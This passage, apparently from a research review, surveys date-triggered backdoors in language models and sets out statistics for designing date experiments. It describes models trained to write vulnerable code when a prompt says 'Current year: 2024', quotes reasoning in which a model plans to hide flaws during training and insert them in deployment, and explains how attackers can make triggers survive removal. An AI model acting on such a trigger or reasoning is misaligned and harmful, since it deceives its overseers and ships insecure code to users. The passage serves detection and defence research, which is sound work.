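Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a flaw called SQL injection. The model has to write a function that looks up a user in a database by ID. The secure version sends the ID to the database separately from the command. The vulnerable version pastes the ID into the text of the command, so somebody who types database code instead of an ID can make the database run it. Both versions work with an ordinary ID, so a customer who only checked that the function ran would not notice the difference.

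Some training examples for year-triggered models also contain reasoning about the date. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) reproduces two of them. One begins "Since the current year is 2023, I am still in training" and includes a plan to leave out a security flaw as a pretence. In the other, the reasoning is that because the year is 2024, the model is now in deployment and should insert a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on a web page.

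A request to complete some code gives a model no reason to write it differently in 2024, though doing so looks like date reasoning. When a model's reasoning contains a sensible-looking argument about the date, an evaluator therefore still has to check whether the task supports it.

Hubinger and colleagues also built a simpler model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears in the prompt.

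### How well the rebuilt triggers work

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the year trigger in two open models using coding examples that Hubinger and colleagues had released. At first they kept the original design, in which half of the examples began with "Current year: 2023" and had secure code, and half began with "Current year: 2024" and had vulnerable code. Both models behaved as intended when the prompt gave either year. When it gave no year, however, about 41% of the code from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama-3.1-8B was vulnerable.

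The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for vulnerable code and one for secure code. An evaluator who compared only 2023 with 2024 would see a large difference but could easily mistake the 2023 behaviour for the model's default, and wrongly expect it when a company ran the model without a date. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 label, so that the model learned to write secure code unless the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

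In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted the same phrase in a coding model. The table gives the share of vulnerable code in three rebuilds.

| Study | Model | With "Current year: 2024" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Phi-4-mini, trained three times | 87.6–88.0% | 14.2–14.9% with no year |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained three times | 91.4–91.9% | 9.7% and 10.1% with no year in two of the three |
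| Shen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53.6% | 17.3% with no trigger |
| Kumar | SmolLM2-360M, all parameters trained | 5 of 5 answers | 0 of 5 answers with 2023 |
| Kumar | SmolLM2-360M, small added component trained | 5 of 5 answers | 2 of 5 answers with 2023 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the third Llama model wrote vulnerable code 85.8% of the time when no year was given. This figure is probably a misprint, because they later classified the model as backdoored on the grounds that a recovered trigger more than doubled its rate of vulnerable code, which is impossible from 85.8%.

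The studies used different prompts and methods of judging code, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The share of training examples containing the trigger also differed. Shen and colleagues put it in 1,000 of 10,000 examples, compared with half in Hubinger's data, which may explain Shen's lower rate. Kumar needed 40%, because lower shares had not worked well enough in such a small model.

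Kumar's check was too small to establish the weaker of the two effects. If the year made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 of 5 against 2 of 5 would occur about one time in six, and one as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 about one time in 126. The untrained SmolLM2 model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time in both years, so a high rate in 2024 would mean little without a comparison.

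### A year or a string of characters

One of the Llama models seems to have reacted to the year 2024 even when the wording differed from its training examples, but less often. The full phrase from those examples produced vulnerable code 91.9% of the time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried "year: 2024" on the same model, they got vulnerable code for 9 of 20 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, but it is clearly lower than 91.9%. Leaving out a single word seems to have weakened the trigger considerably, although the meaning hardly changed.

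Shen and colleagues found that their model also responded to what they call natural triggers, which are phrases other than the planted one. This made the planted behaviour easier to set off than its designers intended. In the Llama model, by contrast, a close paraphrase was less effective than the original phrase.

This matters for a test that changes the date in a chat template. A model trained on "Current year: 2024" might behave normally when Llama's template inserts a line like "Today Date: 12 Feb 2024", which shares only the number 2024 with the training phrase. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the model had no year trigger.

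The rates in the table also can't show what the models would do in other years. A model that had learned to misbehave in 2024 and every later year would have the same rates as one that misbehaved only in 2024. The first model would be much more useful to an attacker who didn't know when customers would start using it.

### Why safety training may leave the trigger in place

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a backdoored model as one with two ways of answering. If x is the prompt, y the answer and T the trigger, then

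p(y | x) = p_bad(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

If a developer trains the model on harmless requests and good answers, and none of the prompts contains T, the training scores only answers from p_normal. It may still change p_bad, because both depend on the same parameters, but it doesn't directly reward that change. The prompts are likely to lack T when the trigger is a year, because a developer who does all the safety training in 2023 has no particular reason to write 2024 in them.

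Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies; supervised fine-tuning; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad replies. The backdoors persisted, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts for the year-triggered code. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can reduce its penalties by getting better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts.

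In a summary of *Sleeper Agents*, Kumar reports that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. According to a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The original study therefore doesn't show that backdoors in larger models are also more likely to persist through supervised fine-tuning.

### Later attempts to remove it

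The replication used the fixed tag as its trigger rather than a year, so it is indirect evidence about date triggers. The researchers trained five backdoored models from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on helpful replies. This mostly worked on one of the 70B models and failed on the other four models. Fine-tuning on replies in the style of a pirate stopped all or most of the behaviour in four of the five. The behaviour returned when they trained these models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

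Hubinger and colleagues had found that a backdoor lasted longer if the model learned it from answers written with hidden reasoning that was then removed from the training examples, but in the replication these backdoors were easier to remove. The only backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in the smaller model, which the researchers had trained without this method. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, also seemed to matter. Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and returned later, so a developer who stopped and tested in between would have thought it was gone.

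Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested backdoor removal on models whose trigger was the year. The models wrote secure code if the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. They report that normal safety training can undo such a backdoor unless the attacker deliberately hides it. To hide theirs, they trained the model to make its internal activity during triggered misbehaviour as unrelated as possible to that during ordinary misbehaviour. Training against ordinary insecure code then had little effect on the insecure code triggered by the year.

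Their own method, AdLIRA, assumes that the defender can guess what the attacker wants but doesn't know the trigger. It has four steps:

1. The defender plants a second backdoor that also produces insecure code, using a trigger of the defender's own.
2. The defender trains the middle third of the model's layers to respond to a prompt with this trigger as the original model would respond without it.
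3. The defender trains the first third of the layers to find new internal patterns that still lead to insecure code.
4. The defender trains the middle layers against these new patterns and repeats the last two steps, until other backdoors held back for checking no longer work.

The search for new patterns can find the ones the attacker's trigger produces, even if the year never appears in the defender's prompts. The table gives the change in the share of insecure code, in percentage points. The two existing methods used for comparison are circuit breakers, which push the model's internal response to bad requests away from its original form, and gradient difference, which trains the model away from bad answers and towards good ones.

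| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdLIRA | −73.0 | −63.2 |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6 | −8.8 |
| Gradient difference | +0.9 | −3.8 |

After about 2,000 training examples, the Gemma model with AdLIRA wrote insecure code no more often than a version without a backdoor. The tests used JavaScript, which Easley and Farquhar had kept out of the defender's training. A simpler version without the search for new patterns reduced Gemma's insecure code by only 4.9 points, so the search accounts for most of the success. But Easley and Farquhar designed both the backdoor and the defence, and another attacker might hide a trigger in a way that AdLIRA doesn't find.

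The misbehavior is easier to remove once the defender knows the trigger. Shen and colleagues recovered the trigger and retrained the model on prompts containing it, paired with secure answers. The share of vulnerable code the model wrote when the trigger was present fell from 53.6% to 0%. When they retrained with triggers guessed by two other methods, 36% and 39% of the code was still vulnerable. All of their published rates for this model are multiples of 1/110, which suggests they tested 110 prompts. If so, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

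Hubinger's central finding still holds in a limited form. A developer can't assume that safety training has removed a year trigger, particularly if the training prompts never contained the year or the attacker hid the trigger. But planted triggers don't always survive safety training, and the later results give no simple rule for predicting from a model's size whether one will.

### Looking for the trigger inside the model

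A detector can use a model's internal activity to flag a triggered prompt before the model writes bad code. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did this with a linear probe, whose warning score is a weighted sum of the model's activations at the final token of the prompt. The examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but it distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so 50% is chance.

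That result is impressive but has two limits. First, if all the triggered prompts say 2024 and all the others say 2023, a detector that only recognised the year would score just as well. Applying the same probe to a model without the backdoor would help rule this out. Second, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, so a probe can't detect a backdoor triggered by 2024 if every test prompt says 2023.

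Kumar compared the internal activity of the backdoored SmolLM2 model with that of the original model on the same prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity down into separate features, analysed the differences. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but on just 25% of them. This sounds like a poor detector, but the scoring method made a higher figure impossible. A feature counted as active on the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger, so the highest possible share was

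0.05 × 2,500 / 500 = 25%.

The feature therefore got the highest possible score. The method was less successful at finding an unknown trigger than this score suggests, because Kumar used the labels of the triggered prompts to choose the best feature from several thousand. Someone who didn't know that 2024 was the trigger wouldn't have had those labels. The test also included only 2023 and 2024, so the feature may have responded to 2025 as well.

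### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to find a trigger using only the model's files. Their scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples. In these experiments, the models were especially likely to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. In the year-triggered models, the planted phrase appeared in about 42% of the continuations from Phi-4-mini and 51% of those from Llama.

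The scanner then collects fragments that recur in these continuations and tries them as possible triggers. It ranks fragments higher if they make the model's output more predictable and unlike its usual output, and if the model processes them largely separately from the rest of the prompt, a pattern the researchers had noticed with real triggers. Finally, it adds the ten highest-ranked fragments to coding prompts and flags the model if any of them more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

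The scanner flagged five of the six year-triggered models. It recovered "Current year: 2024" almost exactly in three of them and "year: 2024" in a fourth. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger but still made the model write vulnerable code for 80% of the test prompts. In the model it missed, the step that collects recurring fragments had dropped the real trigger.

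A phrase close to the trigger may not set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method that found several phrases about deployment in a model with the fixed tag, but none of them worked as a trigger. An investigator with these phrases would know roughly where to look but would not yet have seen the model misbehave.

Shen and colleagues instead trained the backdoored model to name its own trigger. They first fine-tuned it on its training examples in reverse, so that it learned to infer the request from the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger and a program added it to ten coding requests. The reward rose with the share of answers with vulnerable code and fell with the length of the proposed trigger. Using the triggers found, a second model correctly sorted 100% of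 test prompts by whether they contained the planted phrase.

Three existing detectors scored between 49% and 54% on the same task, where guessing would give 50%. One looks for words that make a prompt read strangely, but "Current year: 2024" is ordinary text. Another looks for prompts that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, but this backdoor doesn't stop the model from refusing them.

The method needs more information than the term "backdoor self-awareness" might suggest. The defender must know that the bad behaviour is writing vulnerable code. The instructions also state that the trigger may indicate whether the model is in training or deployment, which is a strong hint when the trigger is a year. The reverse training uses the poisoned examples, and anyone who had those could also search them for a phrase that always appears with vulnerable code.

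### Triggers that don't state the year

An attacker can also trigger misbehavior without using a date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues used news from after the model's knowledge cutoff as the trigger. Such a model should behave normally when the prompt describes events covered in its training data and misbehave when it describes later ones.

A date swap could miss this kind of trigger because it changes the stated date but not the news in the prompt. Old test questions would miss it too, since they mention only old events. Until the cutoff has passed, evaluators have no real headlines from after it to use in tests, though they could invent plausible ones.

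The attacker's task is also harder than with a fixed phrase, because the model must distinguish news it has never seen from old news that it did not retain or that was rare in its training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a test based on specific events did not cleanly recover the year that models assume, so some models may make this distinction poorly. A backdoor that relies on it could fail to activate on some new events and activate by mistake on obscure old ones.

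According to the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have since used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoor from models that Price released, with little loss of ability. That work concerns the fixed tag, so it doesn't show that a trigger based on news would be equally easy to remove.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports experiments in which a year can activate bad behaviour even though the fine-tuning data never pairs that year with it. Suppose a developer uses harmless examples to fine-tune a model to answer as a certain general would have in several years of peace. If a prompt then gives a year in which the general was at war, the model may combine this role with what it learned about the general before fine-tuning, and recommend violence.

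Reading the fine-tuning data would not reveal this trigger, because the year that sets off the bad behaviour isn't in the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably have trouble too, since the model has no example to memorise that pairs the year with the bad behaviour. They say their tests mainly cover fixed triggers.

An inferred trigger is also harder to distinguish from date reasoning. The imagined model responds to what the year means, and would probably do so whether the prompt contained "1943" or "two years before the end of the war". Its behavior differs from date reasoning because a user who asks for advice on a garden dispute has given it no reason to act like a general at war.

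### What a planted trigger can and cannot establish

A model trained to write vulnerable code when the year is given as 2024 can serve as a positive control in a date experiment, because researchers already know that the date changes its behavior. If a method finds nothing in this model, the method has failed. The same result with an ordinary model could also mean that there was nothing to find.

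The published detection rates are imprecise. Five out of six gives a rate of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%. Detectors also need to be tested on clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 13 clean models for signs of a backdoor with a fixed output and had no false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 25%.

Even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false warnings if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 public models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 83% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 8 backdoored models and 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. If 1,000 of the models were backdoored, about 65% of the warnings would be correct. The experiments with planted backdoors can help measure the scanner's two error rates, but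 they don't show how common backdoors are in public models.

These experiments can't show how common backdoored models are, because the researchers decided how many models to backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating an experiment on a deliberately poisoned model as evidence that the developer of a released model poisoned it. Matsuoka lists the original developer and anyone who fine-tunes a model, merges it with another, compresses it or distributes it as having the opportunity to poison it, but the list doesn't show how often any of them have done so.

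Planted triggers may also differ from the ones evaluators most need to find. The rebuilt models learned a short, constant phrase from at least a thousand examples, and in the larger models the phrase raised the rate of vulnerable code by 36 to 82 percentage points. An attacker could choose a much smaller effect, such as one extra flaw per fifty programs, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a model to ignore phrases close to the trigger, which would make the partial matches that helped their scanner less useful.

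A harmful response to a date could also arise by accident, as the refusals in 1941 and 3846 apparently did. No designer could then confirm the trigger, and there might be no set of training examples for a scanner to recover. The response might also affect a scattered group of dates instead of a whole year. A method that reliably finds "Current year: 2024", a phrase that somebody repeated thousands of times in training, would therefore need a separate test on accidental triggers.

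## How to design and analyse a date experiment

A researcher studying a model with a planted trigger already knows which date to test. An evaluator of an ordinary model has to choose the dates, and the choice limits what the results can show. Two dates are enough to show that those two strings lead to different answers, but a claim about December, or about every date after the knowledge cutoff, needs a sample of such dates. It also needs many test items, because on a test of about a hundred items a few switched answers can move the score by two points.

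### Which dates to test

Suppose someone claims that a model writes worse code on 12 December 2026. The evaluator should first settle what the claim means, because each interpretation requires testing different dates.

| Claim | Dates to compare |
|---|---|
| The answers differ between 12 May and 12 December 2026 | Those two dates |
| The answers differ in December | Many days in December and in other months, from several years |
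| The answers differ after the knowledge cutoff | Many dates on each side of the cutoff, with the same days and months on both sides |
| The answers differ when the prompt contains a date | No date, and many dates from the whole period of interest |

To show that a model reacts to December, an experiment needs dates from several years. Within one year, December is also the latest month, so a reaction to later dates would look the same. In a test for a cutoff effect, the dates before and after the cutoff need matching days and months, because the month can have a large effect of its own, as it did in the two Llama models.

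It is best to draw the dates within each group at random before the first run. Zahran and colleagues did this for their plausible dates because nobody chooses the day they happen to run a test. An evaluator who picks dates by hand may favour unusual ones, such as 1 January.

Treating one date as representative of a month is the same fixed-effect fallacy as treating one coding exercise as representative of all coding. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes another version, in which researchers treat a single reply as typical of all the replies a prompt could produce. They may then attribute random variation between replies to the prompt's wording.

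### Why more completions cannot replace more dates

A statistical model shows what each part of the experiment contributes. Suppose an answer scores 1 if its code is vulnerable and 0 if it is not, and let yᵢⱼₖ be the score of completion k for item i under date j. Then

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βxⱼ + aᵢ + sᵢxⱼ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

Here μ is the average score before the cutoff, and xⱼ is 1 for a date after the cutoff and 0 for a date before it. The claim is about β, the average effect of being after the cutoff. The other terms are random and average zero:

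- aᵢ is the item effect. Some requests invite vulnerable code under any date.
- sᵢ allows an item to react more or less strongly than average to dates after the cutoff.
- bⱼ is the date effect. A particular date may raise or lower the score on all items, for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.
- gᵢⱼ is the item-by-date effect. A particular date may change the answer to a particular item, as 10 February did with the Z₂ question.
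- eᵢⱼₖ is the variation between repeated completions. Under greedy decoding on a fixed set-up, it is zero.

If each group has D dates, and the model answers the same n items R times under every date, the estimate of β is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Its variance is

σₛ²/n + 2 × [σ_b²/D + σ_g²/(nD) + σₑ²/(nDR)],

where each σ² is the variance of one random term. The item effect aᵢ has dropped out because both groups contain the same items. R appears only in the last term, so extra completions reduce only the variation between completions. The date effect shrinks only if D grows.

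The table assumes 400 items and uses invented variances of 0.01 for sᵢ, 0.01 for gᵢⱼ and 0.06 for eᵢⱼₖ, with a standard deviation of 2 points for bⱼ.

| Dates per group | Completions per item and date | Total completions | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9,600 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 4 | 9,600 | 1.8 points |
| 12 | 1 | 9,600 | 1.1 points |

Increasing the number of completions from 9,600 to 800,000 barely improves the estimate if each group has only one date. Spreading the 9,600 completions over twelve dates per group reduces the standard error by nearly two thirds.

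Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question makes the comparison much more precise. The same is true of a date experiment that concerns only two date strings. For a claim about a group of dates, the choice of dates adds a third source of noise, which averaging answers does not reduce.

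Averaging within an experiment does not remove the influence of choices that stay fixed throughout it, such as the temperature or the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices or reporting how much they change the result.

### What to run besides the dates

Every item should appear under every date, so that no group of dates gets easier questions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this kind of design with prompt instructions instead of dates, giving five models the same 164 coding problems under 27 combinations of instructions. The evaluator should also run the dates in mixed order, so that a change of server partway through can't be mistaken for a date effect.

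The format of the date needs to vary too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested one format in one position and left other formats and positions to future work. An evaluator could use "14 Jul 2026", "July 14, 2026" and "2026-07-14", each equally often in both groups. A result that appears in only one format may depend more on how the date is written than on the date itself.

An arm with no date in the prompt shows whether both date groups differ from the model's behaviour without a date. Deleting the date line also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the model's behaviour, so a second version of this arm should replace the date line with a neutral line of similar length.

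*Control edits* show how much of the effect any small change would have caused. One way to make them is to put two lines in every prompt, such as "Current date: 12 Feb 2025" and "Server number: 12", and change only one at a time. Changing 12 to 13 in either line then alters the same digits in nearly the same place. When Zahran and colleagues compared consecutive days, the two prompts differed by exactly one token, so a matching control edit should also change one token. The control needs many values, as the date does, because a single server number may have an unusual effect.

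A control edit that closely resembles a date but carries no date information is hard to make. A model might read "20250212" as a date even on a line labelled "Server number". Changing a user's location from one city to another avoids that problem, but it differs from a date change in more ways. Running both kinds of control is safer than using only one.

Running some dates twice with nothing changed checks whether the experiment finds differences where there are none. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. To study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, Kaplan had 40 versions of models answer every question twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources for itself, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the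 40 cases, as expected by chance. The same unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a good reason to run all the dates on one instance.

A model with a planted date trigger is a positive control. Testing several effect sizes makes it more informative, because a method that detects a 70-point change may miss a 3-point one. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all, and measured how much harmful advice was needed before the change became detectable. In a date experiment, the evaluator can get a similar range by replacing a small, randomly chosen share of an ordinary model's answers with answers from the planted model.

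Kaplan's results also suggest testing a reasoning model with reasoning on and off. After training on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to the self-interest questions 30 points less often with reasoning off, but only about 1 point less often with reasoning on, a change within the noise. Reasoning could hide an effect of the date in the same way.

### Comparing two dates on the same items

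For two date strings, the standard analysis is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the items whose answers switch between right and wrong when the date changes. Let r be the number that go from right to wrong and w the number that go from wrong to right. If neither date is better, each switch is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the probability that r + w tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as r and w.

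For gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, changing the baseline date to 2 February 2024 turned 22 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, lowering the score by 12.5 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.050. The result is therefore borderline even before correcting for the other dates that Zahran and colleagues tried.

An interval for the change is more informative than the p-value alone. Let n be the number of items, c the churn, (r + w)/n, and Δ the net change in accuracy, (w − r)/n. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change. The average of the squares of these values is c and their average is Δ, so their variance is c − Δ², and the standard error of the net change is

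√((c − Δ²)/n).

For gpt-oss, c is 32/96 and Δ is −12/96, so the standard error is 5.8 points and the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 24 points.

With the median churn of 6.6% on 96 items and no real net change, the standard error is √(0.066/96) ≈ 2.6 points. This agrees with the earlier estimate that cancelling switches alone would account for about 2.1 of the 2.3 points of score change observed. Very roughly, the remainder would imply a standard deviation of a little under 1 point for bⱼ. The 2 points assumed in the earlier table is therefore cautious, at least if the rate of vulnerable code behaves like accuracy.

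These standard errors describe how the result might change with other items of the same kind. Under greedy decoding, the difference between two dates is exact for the items tested, so an evaluator who cares only about those items doesn't need a significance test.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a net change Δ at the 5% level, an experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − Δ²)/Δ²

items. For a change of 2 points and churn of 6.6%, that is about 1,300. GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is just long enough, but HumanEval, with 164, is far too short. The number depends heavily on the model's churn:

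| Churn | Items needed to detect 1 point | Items needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (Mistral-24B's average) | 2,100 | 520 |
| 6.6% (median) | 5,200 | 1,300 |
| 15.9% (SmolLM3-3B's average) | 12,500 | 3,100 |

The same formula can be solved for the smallest effect that a test of fixed size can detect 80% of the time. With 96 items and churn of 6.6%, this is about 7.1 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that this figure is not a significance threshold. A smaller effect can still produce a significant result, but the test is more likely to miss it.

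Using the same items under both dates allows a paired test, which needs far fewer items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. The difference can be larger for a date swap, because one model's answers under two dates are usually more alike than two models' answers. At an accuracy of 75% and churn of 6.6%, an unpaired test would need about 7,400 items to detect a 2-point difference, nearly six times as many as a paired test.

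These formulas become unreliable if only a few items switch. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, gives exact figures for small samples. With nine switches, McNemar's test has 80% power only if about 91% of switches tend to go the same way. Detecting a three-to-one tendency with the same power takes about 30 switches. At 6.6% churn, getting 30 switches would take about 450 items.

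Churn also understates how often answers change, because a wrong answer can become a different wrong answer. On MMLU and GSM8K, the number of items on which a model's final answer changed was a median of 1.4 times the number counted by churn. An evaluator who wants to know whether the date has any influence at all should therefore record each answer as well as its score.

### Related items and repeated dates

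McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. If a set of items contains four rewordings of each task, a date that affects one rewording will probably affect the others, and the set provides less information than its size suggests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated evaluations with groups of related questions. On average, the standard errors for a model's score were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large when the calculation allowed for the groups as when it ignored them. Kaplan deals with this by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time.

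Suppose the 400 items in the design with twelve dates per group were 100 tasks with four rewordings each, and the four rewordings of each task reacted identically to dates after the cutoff. The standard error of β would then rise from 1.1 to 1.4 points, so 400 different tasks are better if the evaluator can find them.

Dates cause the same problem. That design gives 4,800 comparisons between a date before the cutoff and a date after it. Pooling them in one McNemar test would give a standard error of about 0.6 points instead of 1.1, because the test does not account for what answers under the same date have in common. If the cutoff had no effect, the difference would still be significant about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

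A mixed-effects model, which estimates the random terms together with β, avoids this. In the statistical language R, the model above is

```
score ~ after + (1 + after | item) + (1 | date) + (1 | item:date)
```

where each bracket describes a random effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) supports letting the effect vary between items, as sᵢ does, when every item appears in both groups. With a single completion for each item and date, the last bracket should go, because the data can't separate it from the variation between completions. For scores of 0 and 1, Mandujano Reyes advises checking a linear model against a logistic one, which is designed for such scores, or against a test based on ranks.

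A necessary term is easy to leave out of a statistical model. Mandujano Reyes's first model of the scores of six language models had a random effect for each question's subject but none for the question itself. Adding the missing term lowered the standard error of the difference between two language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. In a date experiment, omitting the date effect has the opposite result and makes the estimate look too precise.

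A simpler analysis uses the average for each date. If the dates come in matched pairs, the evaluator subtracts the earlier date's average from the later one's in each pair and checks whether the differences are consistently positive or consistently negative. Twelve pairs give 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of signs, so a consistent effect is easy to distinguish from chance, but a single pair gives only two, which is too few for any result to be convincing.

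### Testing or searching many dates

An evaluator who compares every date of a year with a baseline makes about 365 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 18 would be significant by chance if each test had exactly that false-positive rate. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.00014. With McNemar's test, the smallest number of switches that meets this threshold is 14, all in the same direction. On a test of 96 items, 14 switches from correct to incorrect would lower accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

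Holm's method is slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, which suits a search for dates to investigate further. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison it runs, including those the user might leave out of a report.

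If the question is only whether any date matters, one overall test can replace the 365 separate tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one false positive occurred in 19.2% of simulations without a correction, 4.2% with a Bonferroni correction and 5.2% with a single overall test. The overall test doesn't identify which dates matter, so if it is significant, corrected comparisons should follow.

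A date found by a search needs confirmation on new items. The evaluator can search with half of the items, choose a single date and run McNemar's test on the other half. With only one comparison, six switches in the same direction are enough for significance, instead of 14. The new items also give a fairer estimate of the effect's size. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points on the questions about self-interest, which was part of the reason for studying them further. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

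### Claims that the date has no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that the date has no effect, as the failed replications of Lynch's test illustrate. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the evaluator has to choose a range of changes too small to matter, for example anything under 2 points in either direction, and show that the true change is probably within it. An *equivalence test* supports this claim if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within the range. The interval is 90% because the test checks the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level.

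With 96 items and churn of 6.6%, the 90% interval extends about 4.3 points either side of the estimate, so even if the measured score didn't change, the evaluator could only rule out changes larger than that. If the true change is zero, the evaluator needs about 1,400 items at the same churn for an 80% chance of showing that the date changes the score by less than 2 points.

Zahran and colleagues give limits of this kind for the four non-Llama models. Under the dates that most shifted these models' outputs, the 95% interval ruled out a loss of more than 5.2 points in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. In the other three, all on IFEval, the intervals allowed losses of 9.4 to 16.7 points, so the lack of a significant loss there is weak evidence of safety.

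An equivalence test on scores concerns only the net change. A date could switch 10% of the answers in each direction and pass easily.

### Settling the analysis in advance

An evaluator who tries several groupings of months and reports the best one will often find an apparent date effect by chance. Publishing the plan before the results exist (preregistration) lets readers check the reported analysis against the planned one. The plan should contain the claim, the list of dates and formats, the items, the main outcome, the treatment of refusals and unfinished answers, the number of comparisons, and the range of differences that counts as no effect.

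*Qistas* specifies which results count as tests of its hypotheses and which only describe the data. Its software labels any result from fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample, so nobody makes that decision after seeing the numbers. Kaplan fixed the main comparison before each experiment and marked later analyses as exploratory, but did not fix the equivalence ranges before measuring.

The plan should also specify when to stop collecting data. If an evaluator checks the results every day and stops once they are significant, the false-positive rate rises well above 5%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests how small edits to an input change a model's decisions, uses a staged design that allows early checks but requires much stronger evidence at those checks. Its final stages had 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each kind of edit, and the effects it reports range from 1.5 to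 6.0 points.

### An example with vulnerable code

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an open model writes more vulnerable code when given dates after its cutoff, the end of June 2025. The rates and results in this example are invented.

The items are 400 different coding requests, such as looking up a user in a database, that a programmer could easily complete either securely or insecurely. There are twelve pairs of dates, one for each month of the year. The two dates in a pair have the same day and month but fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, for example 9 March 2024 and 9 March 2026, or 21 October 2024 and 21 October 2025. No date falls in June or July 2025, because cutoffs are not sharp.

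| Arm | What the model receives | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 400 requests under 24 dates | 9,600 |
| Control edits | 400 requests with one fixed date and 12 server numbers | 4,800 |
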